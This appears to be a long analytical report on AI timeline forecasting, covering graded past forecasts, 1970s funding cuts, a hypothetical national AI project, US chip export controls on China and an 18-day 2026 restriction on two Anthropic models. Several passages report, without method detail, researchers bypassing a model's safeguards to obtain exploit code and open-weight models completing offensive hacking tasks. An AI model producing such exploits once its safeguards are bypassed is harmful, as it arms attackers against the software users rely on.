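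Kokotajlo mostly agrees. In an interview with Collier, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), he reviews the essay year by year. He had foreseen chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves before answering, then groups of agents that check each other's work. He had also expected AI revenue to cover the cost of $100 million training runs by 2023. But he had predicted a flood of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate systems for each ideology, and neither happened as he described.

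Kokotajlo's explanation shows why politics is harder to forecast. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to be moderating content in ways that favored the left. He assumed that they would continue, that AI would make their moderation more effective, and that conservatives would respond by building their own platforms. Instead, some companies sided with Donald Trump and others became more neutral. Kokotajlo had extended a political trend much as he extended the trend in model size, but the political trend reversed.

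Political predictions are also harder to grade. Kokotajlo now thinks the effect of AI propaganda might be as large as he predicted or close to zero. It's hard to tell which, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

He correctly predicted American restrictions on chip exports to China, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out that he expected them in mid-2024 and they came in late 2022. An error of a year and a half is small for a prediction made in 2021, but in a forecast of a milestone two years away, it could determine whether a restriction comes in time to matter.

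The next scenario is *AI 2027*, whose authors have graded its first year themselves. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5% in mid-2025, compared with the 85% the scenario predicted. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead, but the top American companies were at most two months apart.

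In February 2026, graders estimated that progress was running at 65% of the scenario's predicted pace. At that rate, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. That estimate is already out of date. In a later exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders put revenue further ahead of the scenario and valuations about on track. By November, AI was speeding up research at Anthropic about five months ahead of the scenario, so the technical forecast, which had looked too fast in February, now looked too slow.

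The predictions for 2025 contained little politics, so they barely tested the authors' political judgment. A better test was the scenario's prediction that China would centralize its AI laboratories and computing power by mid-2026. Nardo (2026) points out in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently.

Some evidence points the other way. In the scenario, people sympathetic to AI safety are sidelined or fired from the leading company in May 2027 as suspected whistleblowers. Well before that date, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and FutureSearch sees the same political logic in that order. But in this case the government punished a whole company, and a federal judge blocked the designation behind the ban. The resemblance is real but loose, and loose matches can be found for many predictions once the outcome is known.

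Leopold Aschenbrenner's record is similar. His 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027 and a government-run project to build it. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open, and two as too early to grade. According to a comment on *How did Leo do evaluating Situational Awareness* (2026), the three on track are about capabilities, the scaling of compute, and capital spending, while the prediction of a government project is still open. The prediction rated wrong was that openly available models would fade. Chinese open models are a few months behind the best models, which weakens the essay's geopolitical argument.

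### Putting a number on the end of business as usual

Writing on December 1, 2026, Nardo concludes from this record that AI forecasters did well by taking steady trends seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction. Nardo argues that the future of AI now depends more on whether the US and China negotiate, how the public reacts to accidents and job losses, and who influences the president, which can't be predicted by extending trends. Nardo adds that the AI Futures Project treats the political response as outside its model.

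The lesson is plausible, but the evidence for it is a few scenarios, two of them led by the same person. Technical forecasts have also been wrong in both directions. Epoch AI found that forecasters as a group expected too much of AI in 2025, and LEAP's panel then expected too little in 2026. Politics can sometimes be predicted, since superforecasters built their record on political questions, though these were narrow and had near deadlines. Whether a treaty will stop AI research before 2035 is a different kind of question, because nothing like that has happened before.

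A forecaster who wants an overall date still needs a probability for political disruption. Given this record, a wide range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure. The estimate should cover interventions that speed AI up as well as ones that slow it down.

The 2023 paper puts the chance of avoiding derailment by regulation at 70%. If that chance could be anything from 40% to 95%, the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 would be between 0.2% and 0.5% under the paper's own technical estimates. With each technical and industrial condition at 95%, that range would be 17% to 40%.

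## Public research funding: cuts in the 1970s and government programmes today

The 2023 paper by Sanders and a co-author estimates separate probabilities that regulation, war, pandemic and depression will derail AI, but gives none for a government ending its research funding. Between 1966 and the mid-1970s, the US and British governments stopped funding parts of AI research, and popular histories refer to the years that followed as the first "AI winter". The US military funded most of the field at the time, so if public funding determines how fast AI advances, those cuts should have delayed it.

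### What governments cut

Machine translation was the first field to lose its funding. The US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the CIA had spent about a decade funding attempts to translate Russian by computer. In 1964 they set up a committee, ALPAC, to judge the results. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), concluded that there was no useful machine translation and no immediate prospect of any. Hutchins (1996) recounts in *ALPAC* that the committee also doubted that anyone needed it. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them a month.

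ALPAC put spending on machine translation at $20 million over ten years. Hutchins thinks $12–13 million is closer, because ALPAC's total included computer equipment and research abroad. After ALPAC's report, substantial US funding for machine translation ended for about twenty years. But projects at Washington, Michigan and Harvard had ended before the report, and the one at Georgetown, which ALPAC singled out for criticism, had received no funding since 1963. The project at Wayne State University continued until 1972 and the one at the University of Texas until 1975. The German company Siemens paid to revive the Texas project in 1978.

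In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician with no expertise in AI, to review the field. In the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), he backed industrial automation and computer studies of the brain, but opposed funding attempts to unite the two in a general science of machine intelligence. Agar (2020) found in *What is science for?* that the council had given this apparently independent review a preliminary steer. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM), the historian Thomas Haigh goes further and says the council wanted grounds to withdraw money from one laboratory, Donald Michie's in Edinburgh. The policy didn't last. Roger Needham, a computer scientist who had largely agreed with Lighthill in 1973, co-wrote a 1982 review that recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

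The American cuts of the 1970s affected the conditions on research funding more than the amount. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 limited the Department of Defense to research with a direct military use, and in 1973 Congress applied a similar rule to the department's research agency, DARPA. According to the National Academies' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, funding for the three main AI centers, at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, hardly fell, but DARPA demanded more progress reports and more tangible results.

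DARPA moved money away from robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute in particular. It also ended a speech understanding program that had cost $3 million a year for five years, after a dispute over whether the best system had passed its test. The program's founder had intended to run it for another five years, which would have cost $15 million at the same rate.

### Whether the cuts delayed AI

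Haigh doubts there was a general AI winter in the 1970s. Membership of the main American society for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, the years usually described as the worst. He thinks the cuts mostly hit a few elite laboratories, whose members later wrote the field's histories. Membership measures interest rather than results, so the field could have grown while its most ambitious projects were short of money. Still, the figures are evidence against the idea that researchers left in large numbers.

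Speech recognition offers a way to compare the effects of funding and hardware. James and Janet Baker worked on the DARPA program at Carnegie Mellon before moving to IBM in 1975, where they built a system with a 1,000-word vocabulary that took about an hour to decode one spoken sentence. If the sentence took five seconds to say, their computer was about 720 times too slow to keep up with speech. If computer speed doubled every 18 months, a common rule of thumb, closing that gap would take about 14 years. The Bakers left IBM in 1979, and late in 1993 they decided that desktop computers would soon be fast enough. Their company, Dragon Systems, released a 23,000-word dictation program in 1997.

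DARPA resumed large-scale funding for speech research in 1984, after a gap of about eight years during which IBM and others continued the work. Steady public funding might have produced better algorithms sooner, but dictation software could hardly have reached ordinary users much before desktop computers were powerful enough to run it.

Lighthill correctly identified a deeper problem in much of the rest of AI. Many programs searched through possible moves in a game or steps in a proof, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the length of the search. With ten options at each step, a computer 1,000 times faster can look only three steps further ahead. More funding for the same methods would therefore have achieved very little.

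The money lost to the cuts would probably also have gone to the same methods. Today's models descend from work on networks of simulated neurons, but the four founders who led the field's top laboratories and won its highest award all preferred hand-coded rules. The summary of *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, links a later loss of faith in the dominant approaches to new openings for other ideas, so a funding cut may even have helped neural networks.

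The 1980s provide a rough test of whether more funding speeds progress. In 1983 DARPA announced a ten-year, $1 billion program called Strategic Computing, and total federal funding for AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, but general AI did not come visibly closer. The money trained students and advanced speech recognition. It also fed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh describes the collapse of that boom as the start of the real AI winter, a two-decade slump.

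The cuts therefore probably delayed some applications by a few years and general AI only slightly. This judgment is uncertain because nobody can know what the people who lost their grants would have discovered.

### Public and private money in 2026

Haigh argues that early AI was so vulnerable to shifts in government agencies' attitudes because a few laboratories did most of the work, needed expensive computers, and had no product that might attract other sponsors. Frontier AI work is still concentrated in a few companies that need expensive computers, but these companies have products that can attract other funding.

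In the 1960s DARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. In 2026 the NSF's entire research account, which covers every field from biology to engineering, is $7.18 billion, according to Widder (2026), in *IMHO*. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. These companies raise their own money from customers and investors, so a cut to the science budget barely touches them. (They could still run short of private finance.)

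Congress gave the NSF the same research budget in 2026 as in 2024, but Widder calculates that the agency's six traditional research directorates, one of which covers computer science, lost $860 million between them, or 16%. Part of that money went to a newer directorate for commercial technology, which grew by 46%. The agency also withheld $1.4 billion that Congress had intended for research, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026).

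The 2027 budget is unsettled. McKenzie (2026) reports in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* that senators, unlike the House, have proposed a modest increase for the NSF. Temporary funding runs out on December 11.

AI has fared better than other sciences in these disputes. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the White House made the pledge while conceding that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. Similarly, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, the president asked for $7.14 billion for the department's Office of Science, down from $8.25 billion. The request moved $1.2 billion to a new office for AI and quantum computing, which more than accounts for the cut. House appropriators refused to fund the new office and offered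 the Office of Science $8.53 billion instead.

By a rough calculation, such changes should have little effect on an AI timeline. If public money is 5% of all spending on AI research and a government cuts it by a fifth, total spending falls by 1%. The AI researchers surveyed in 2022 thought that halving funding would have reduced progress over the previous decade by 35%. If smaller cuts have proportional effects, a 1% cut would slow progress by 0.7%, and a milestone ten years away would arrive nearly four weeks late.

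This treats all research money as interchangeable, but public money pays for some things that companies don't, most importantly training. About 80% of NSF money goes to colleges and universities, whereas the law directed 41% of the commercial technology directorate's 2025 budget to small businesses, so shifting money to the directorate leaves less for students. A doctorate takes around five years, so a student who fails to get a place in 2026 would have become a researcher in about 2031. That is too late to affect a forecast of automated AI research in 2027, but it could matter a good deal if the experts who expect AGI around 2050 are right.

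The government is replacing a little of this. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership* (2026) announces training at national laboratories and with companies for scientists who will work with AI.

Academic safety research is also more exposed to public funding cuts than AI companies are, because university groups rely on grants for salaries and computing. Some of the relevant work is outside computer science, such as research on how governments and employers might cope with fast AI progress. The NSF's social science directorate, a natural funder for that research, lost 40% of its budget in two years.

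### How much a national project could speed things up

A government could also try to speed AI up. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated for Epoch AI what such a project could build. They assumed the government would pool private companies' chips and spend about $244 billion a year for three years, which is 0.8% of GDP, the same share as the Apollo program at its peak.

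They measured the result in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations in a training run. In their calculation, 80% of the money buys hardware, each dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, and chips improve by 30% a year. The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% of the chips' full speed, and simpler number formats double the output:

$$0.8\,(1 + 1.3 + 1.3^2) \times (2.44 \times 10^{11}) \times (2.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (8.64 \times 10^{6}) \times 0.4 \times 2 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{29}$$

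A second method, which extended the growth in Nvidia's sales, gave 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Berg and Ho settled on about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, which they estimated was about two years ahead of the trend. That was 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and about 500 times the largest run at the time. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply that.

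Berg and Ho list several reasons this might be too optimistic. A war over Taiwan might prompt the project, but it could also cut off the project's supply of chips. Engineers also normally scale up in stages, with test runs that take time however much money is available.

The estimate is also out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4 in mid-2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, private companies would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in spring 2029, which cuts the project's lead from two years to about 15 months. Nobody launched the project in 2025, and if the government began the same three-year plan in January 2027, it would finish at the end of 2029. If the private trend held, companies would have overtaken the project by then, even after allowing for better chips.

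The government could still consolidate the companies' resources. Berg and Ho estimate that putting all the companies' chips under one organization would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, and that this alone would bring the scaling of training runs forward by about a year. It would bring capabilities forward by less, because software is also improving. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, effective compute grows about fiftyfold a year, and a one-time gain of four to five times equals only four or five months of progress. Pooling the companies' researchers and secrets might add to that gain, while government secrecy and procurement rules might cancel it out. Nationalization could therefore affect who controls the most capable systems more than when they arrive.

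### What the Genesis Mission pays for

In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program that its founders compared to the Manhattan Project. It aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, not to build AGI.

In *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, the think tank IFP counts $320 million for a shared computing and data platform and $294 million for research teams. Most of the money comes from the department's regular budget. The total, $614 million, is about 0.25% of what Berg and Ho's project would spend in a year, and less than Anthropic now spends on compute in a week.

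The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes 12 of the larger awards, which total $159 million. The winning teams will simulate a fusion reactor, map underground heat, design enzymes and run particle accelerators. The department calls the AI in these projects "Super Intelligence", but it has little to do with the superintelligence whose arrival forecasters try to predict.

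A few parts of the mission could speed up AI development, including work on chip design and on building data centers faster. But the government is mainly a customer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia are among at least 24 organizations that have signed agreements with the department, and the department expects members of its industry consortium to contribute computing power, AI access or expertise. IFP suggests that the department might do better as a coordinator than as a leader in computing, because industry can easily outspend it.

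### Paying for safety without moving the date

Public funding could affect the consequences of advanced AI more than its timing. Suppose AI that can disable power grids will exist from the start of 2028, and utilities will need until the start of 2030 to protect themselves. If each year of exposure carries a 10% chance of a major attack, the total risk is 19%. Grants that helped utilities finish a year sooner would reduce the risk to 10% without changing when the AI arrives. A one-year delay in the AI's arrival would reduce it by the same amount.

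Funding for AI safety research is small compared with spending on capability. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker behind the AGI forecasting contest, offered roughly $40 million for technical safety research. That July the UK's AI Security Institute opened a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Together these equal about what Anthropic currently spends on compute in half a day. These figures exclude the AI companies' own safety teams, which may well cost more.

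Governments also fund defensive research under other names. The National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists a cybersecurity program, Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, alongside AI among its agency-wide investments. IFP's summary of the Genesis Mission's aims includes detecting nuclear threats but does not mention keeping AI systems under control.

Government spending on AI safety can also affect when transformative AI arrives. When DARPA resumed funding speech recognition in the 1980s, it agreed on careful evaluations with the researchers in advance to avoid another argument over test results. The yearly tests showed which techniques worked best, and other groups quickly copied them. Governments that pay for better tests of dangerous abilities might speed up AI in the same way.

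The power grid example also depends on engineers knowing what to build and needing only the money to build it sooner. That is true of much of cybersecurity, but not of controlling an AI more capable than its developers. Nobody knows how many years of research a reliable method would take, so nobody can work out how much time a given grant would save.

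## Export controls on AI chips and what they did to China's timeline

Cuts to science budgets barely affect the largest AI companies, but a government can slow AI development by restricting the chips that companies can buy. The United States has done this to China since October 2022, so business as usual ended for Chinese developers nearly two months before ChatGPT was released. Every forecast for China since then has been for a country under export controls, and nobody can observe how fast it would have progressed without them.

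### Tightening, loosening and tightening again

ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) dates the policy to 2022, when the Biden administration began requiring licenses to send certain advanced chips to China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export office, closed some loopholes. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, BIS changed the technical limits for which chips need a license and told companies to notify it before exporting chips just below those limits. The 2023 rules also covered Chinese-owned companies outside China. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this part still applied.

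In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled the export of some model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In November BIS suspended for one year another rule, which had extended restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies (*One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2025).

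A larger loosening followed in December 2025, when Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US received 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses for such chips and began to judge each application separately. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Federal Register, 2026), which set out this change, also limits a product's shipments to China to half the number shipped to American customers.

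The policy tightened again in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new license requirement for chips in data centers anywhere in the world that supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is the combined performance of about 760 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip design. Data centers that already have such customers must get a license within 90 days. Exporters also need licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although there is an exemption for companies based in the US (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026).

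These decisions depend heavily on diplomacy. BIS announced the November rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet China's leader, Xi Jinping. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Trump also suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips, to avoid a "blow up" with China. Anyone forecasting China's chip supply therefore also has to predict relations between the two governments.

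### How Chinese companies get compute

A company with fewer chips trains smaller models and tests fewer ideas. Its engineers have a strong reason to make their software more efficient, and some Chinese companies did this very well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's research, includes a January 2025 analysis that describes DeepSeek's R1 model as rivaling OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. The controls don't fully explain these gains, because American companies also have a financial reason to make training and answers cheaper.

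Chinese companies also got restricted chips by other routes. The research firm SemiAnalysis says more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that is roughly a million chips. According to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026, that he believed smuggling was happening.

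Chinese companies found it simpler to rent chips abroad than to smuggle them in. A company could train a model over the internet on chips in Malaysia without importing anything, and the controls largely allowed this until November 2026. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or canceled since the rules changed. It expects that Chinese companies may move training back to China and run finished models abroad, which would put more pressure on China's domestic chip supply.

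### When China could make its own advanced chips

China could escape the controls by making good enough chips itself. The hardest equipment to replace is the photolithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch company ASML dominates this market. Its immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can produce chips of the 7-nanometer generation, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC first made in 2018. Chips of the 5-nanometer generation and later need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, and TSMC now makes 2-nanometer chips.

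No extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine has entered China, because the US persuaded the Netherlands to block a sale in 2019. But China imported about 180 of the less advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines between 2021 and 2024. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that country-wide controls had blocked only the most advanced chipmaking equipment, and that toolmakers continued to sell China large amounts of other capable machinery.

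AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026, uses ASML's history to estimate when China will have its own lithography machines in large-scale commercial use. One method adds the time the world's chip industry needed to the year China started. The industry took 23 years to get from the first commercial EUV program, in 1997, to TSMC's 5-nanometer production in 2020. Adding 23 years gives 2038 if China's start is set at 2015, when it made EUV a national goal, or 2044 if it is set at 2021, when its efforts became serious.

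The second method matches China's best machine, an EUV prototype reported in 2025, to the ASML machines it resembles. ASML shipped those demonstration tools between 2006 and 2008, 12 to 14 years before TSMC's 5-nanometer production. If China takes as long, it will reach that stage between 2037 and 2039.

| Chinese machines in large-scale use | Industry's history | China's current machines |
|---|---|---|
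| DUV, for 7-nanometer chips | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV, for 5-nanometer chips | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

The two methods give similar dates, but both depend on the experience of essentially one company. China could be faster because it knows which approach worked. For example, ASML tried xenon in its light source before settling on tin droplets, and China can skip that step. China has also hired former ASML employees, salvaged parts from old machines and set up a state fund that, in its current phase, aims to invest $48 billion across the chip industry.

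Other differences could make China slower. ASML developed its machines alongside TSMC and drew on suppliers that already led the world in optics and lasers. Chinese chip factories prefer ASML's machines when they can get them, so Chinese toolmakers get little of the practice they need. SMEE, the older of China's two main lithography firms, built a prototype 90-nanometer machine in 2011 and still hasn't sold it commercially.

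Chinese officials hope to move much faster. Tom's Hardware reports a target of producing chips with a Chinese EUV machine by 2028, while Reuters' sources consider 2030 more realistic. The forecast could still be right even if that happens, because making a few working chips is much easier than making a profitable product. ASML had arguably pre-commercial machines for 13 years before factories used EUV commercially in 2019. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) lists memory production as another hard bottleneck.

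How much these dates matter depends on when advanced AI arrives. If AI can take over AI research in 2027, Chinese companies will still be using imported, smuggled, rented and weaker domestic chips. If AGI arrives closer to 2050, the LEAP experts' date, China will probably have had its own EUV machines for years.

The AI Futures Project's lithography dates are also hard to combine with its other forecasts. If AI beats top human experts before 2028, as Lifland and colleagues think it may, it might greatly shorten engineering work that took ASML's staff decades, although the AI would still have to wait for physical experiments. The lithography forecast lists help from AI as a large source of uncertainty but doesn't include it in the calculated dates.

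### How far behind Chinese models are

Most measurements of the gap between Chinese and American AI compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, whose weights companies don't release. This is a fair stand-in because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. The usual method is to take an open model's score and count how many months earlier a closed model reached it.

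yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* applies this method to the general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and finds that the best open model in mid-2026, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 3.4 months behind. Epoch AI uses its own Capabilities Index and built a separate index for cybersecurity, on which the best open model in October was Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports hacking tests that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran itself on two earlier Chinese models. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine public benchmarks with results on eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

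| Source | What it tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | General ability, mid-2026 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

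The gap is wider on private benchmarks, which suggests that developers of open models may tune them to well-known tests. If so, the shortest estimates understate the gap. The trend is also uncertain. By yaroslavvb's calculation, the gap peaked at nearly ten months around the release of DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and later shrank to between two and three and a half months. But in the comparison of public and private benchmarks, the gap was smallest in January 2025, one month after that peak, when DeepSeek released R1. AISI found that the cybersecurity gap, which was 6–10 months for most of 2025, had since narrowed.

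The gap in ability can also grow even if the gap in months does not. If the leading companies have all doubled their pace, as METR thinks Anthropic probably has, a three-month gap now covers as much progress as a six-month gap did in early 2025. These comparisons leave out the stronger models that companies have not released.

### Why a short gap doesn't show that the controls failed

A large shortage of chips may produce only a short delay. With Epoch AI's growth rates, effective compute at the frontier grows about fiftyfold a year. If a Chinese company has equally good software but an American rival has $r$ times as much compute, the Chinese company's lag in years is

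$$\text{lag} = \frac{\ln r}{\ln 50}$$

A fivefold disadvantage in compute gives a lag of about five months, or between three and a half and eight months across Epoch AI's wide range for software progress. The measured gaps are therefore compatible with export controls having deprived Chinese companies of most of the compute they wanted.

The calculation assumes that software ideas spread freely. Suppose instead that the Chinese company had to develop all its software alone, with as many researchers as its rival but a fifth of the compute for experiments. Under Cotra's assumption that labor and compute matter equally, its software would improve at 45% of the rival's pace, and its lag would grow by about four months a year. After four years of controls, it would be about 20 months behind. Chinese companies are much closer to the leaders than that, so either they had more compute than this example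 assumes or they learned a lot from the leaders.

Engineers at labs that are behind can read published research and train a model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. They also know in advance that a goal is reachable, so they pay for fewer failed experiments. The newsletter Interconnects argues that closed models keep making new kinds of valuable work possible and open models keep catching up, a pattern that could last for years without the followers taking the lead.

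Nobody knows what the gap would be without the controls. Chinese companies might have caught up or moved ahead, or the gap might be the same because something else, such as money, causes it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term course of open models as more a question of economics than of ability. If that is right, companies with more revenue to invest might stay ahead even if everyone could buy the same chips.

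The short gap is also weak evidence about what strict controls would do, since companies could rent restricted chips abroad for most of the period and smugglers brought in others. Benchmark scores don't show how many copies of a model a company can run. That number will matter more if AI takes over research, because a country with few chips could have a model that does excellent research and still be unable to run many copies of it.

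The export controls have probably delayed Chinese AI by months rather than years so far, but the evidence is compatible with almost no delay. The effect could grow if American companies stop releasing the models that others copy and use their larger supply of chips to automate research.

### Efficient models that anyone can download

The controls may also have changed the risks, because more people, including criminals, can use a model that runs on few chips. Users can also remove the safeguards from a model with open weights. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes, already public but not yet sent to users, into working attacks for about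 $1,000 each.

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's center for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but that the strongest closed American models were significantly more capable.

It is harder to judge whether the chip controls led Chinese companies to publish their models' weights. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests that publishing weights could spread Moonshot's K3 model far beyond the company's own computers. This is especially attractive to a company that can't buy enough chips to serve its customers, because people who download the model supply their own chips.

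Companies without a chip shortage also publish weights. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* identifies Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 as the first open model to approach the frontier. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Nvidia is expanding its own family of open models, hoping to sell more chips. Chinese companies also kept publishing weights after the US loosened its rules in January 2026. This is weak evidence, though, because permission to apply for a license doesn't guarantee a supply of chips.

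Chinese companies probably release their models openly mainly for commercial reasons, though the chip shortage adds to these. The controls may have contributed more by encouraging Chinese engineers to make models cheap to run. By Epoch AI's figures, a hacking ability that first appears in a closed American model is available in a downloadable one about half a year later, so defenders have roughly that long to prepare. But fewer chips in China should also mean fewer companies able to build the most capable systems, which may reduce the risk that one of them loses control of its AI.

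### Eighteen days in June 2026

The November chip rule gave existing data centers 90 days to get a license. Anthropic had no such warning in June, when the government restricted two of its models three days after their release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside and outside the US, including its own employees. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

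The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. If so, the order withheld from foreigners a capability they could already get from a Chinese company.

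The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, after they had been in place for 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and a share of its computing power for testing. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce".

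Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known use of US export controls against a specific frontier model. The government had given little sign of it in the preceding months. It had declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which included controls on model weights, and ten days before the directive it had issued an executive order on promoting AI innovation and security. In November it formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the export category for model weights.

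The directive hardly affected any timeline. Even if all research at Anthropic had stopped while it was in force, the company would have lost 18 days. A lasting order could have delayed the company much longer, because Anthropic's foreign employees would have had to work without its best models while their colleagues and competitors kept using AI to speed up research.

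## If growth in compute slows because money, power or chips run short

A fall in investment or a shortage of electricity could slow AI companies everywhere, while export controls keep chips from companies in one country. In November 2025 Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending plans to estimate how much such a slowdown would delay progress, as measured by METR's time horizon. They found that AI able to do a month-long software task would arrive four to seven years later than the trend suggests, depending on how reliable it has to be.

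### Why time horizons would slow along with compute

The argument starts from two trends. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's research compute grew exponentially at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. Research compute includes training runs and experiments but not the compute used to answer customers. The compute trend is less certain, because Whitfill and colleagues had to reconstruct it from tax filings and spending estimates and guess which chips the money had bought.

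Two equations link the trends. In the first, the time horizon $H$ depends only on effective compute, which is training compute $C$ times software efficiency $S$:

$$H = F(C \times S)$$

In the second, software improves because companies run experiments, which use an amount of compute $K$:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} \propto S^{1-\beta} K^{\lambda}$$

A larger $\lambda$ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger $\beta$ means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Dividing both sides by $S$ shows that the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to $K^{\lambda}/S^{\beta}$. When software lags behind the growth in experiments, this ratio rises and software speeds up. When software gets ahead, the ratio falls and software slows down. Within months, growth settles at the rate that keeps the ratio constant:

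$$g_S = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_K$$

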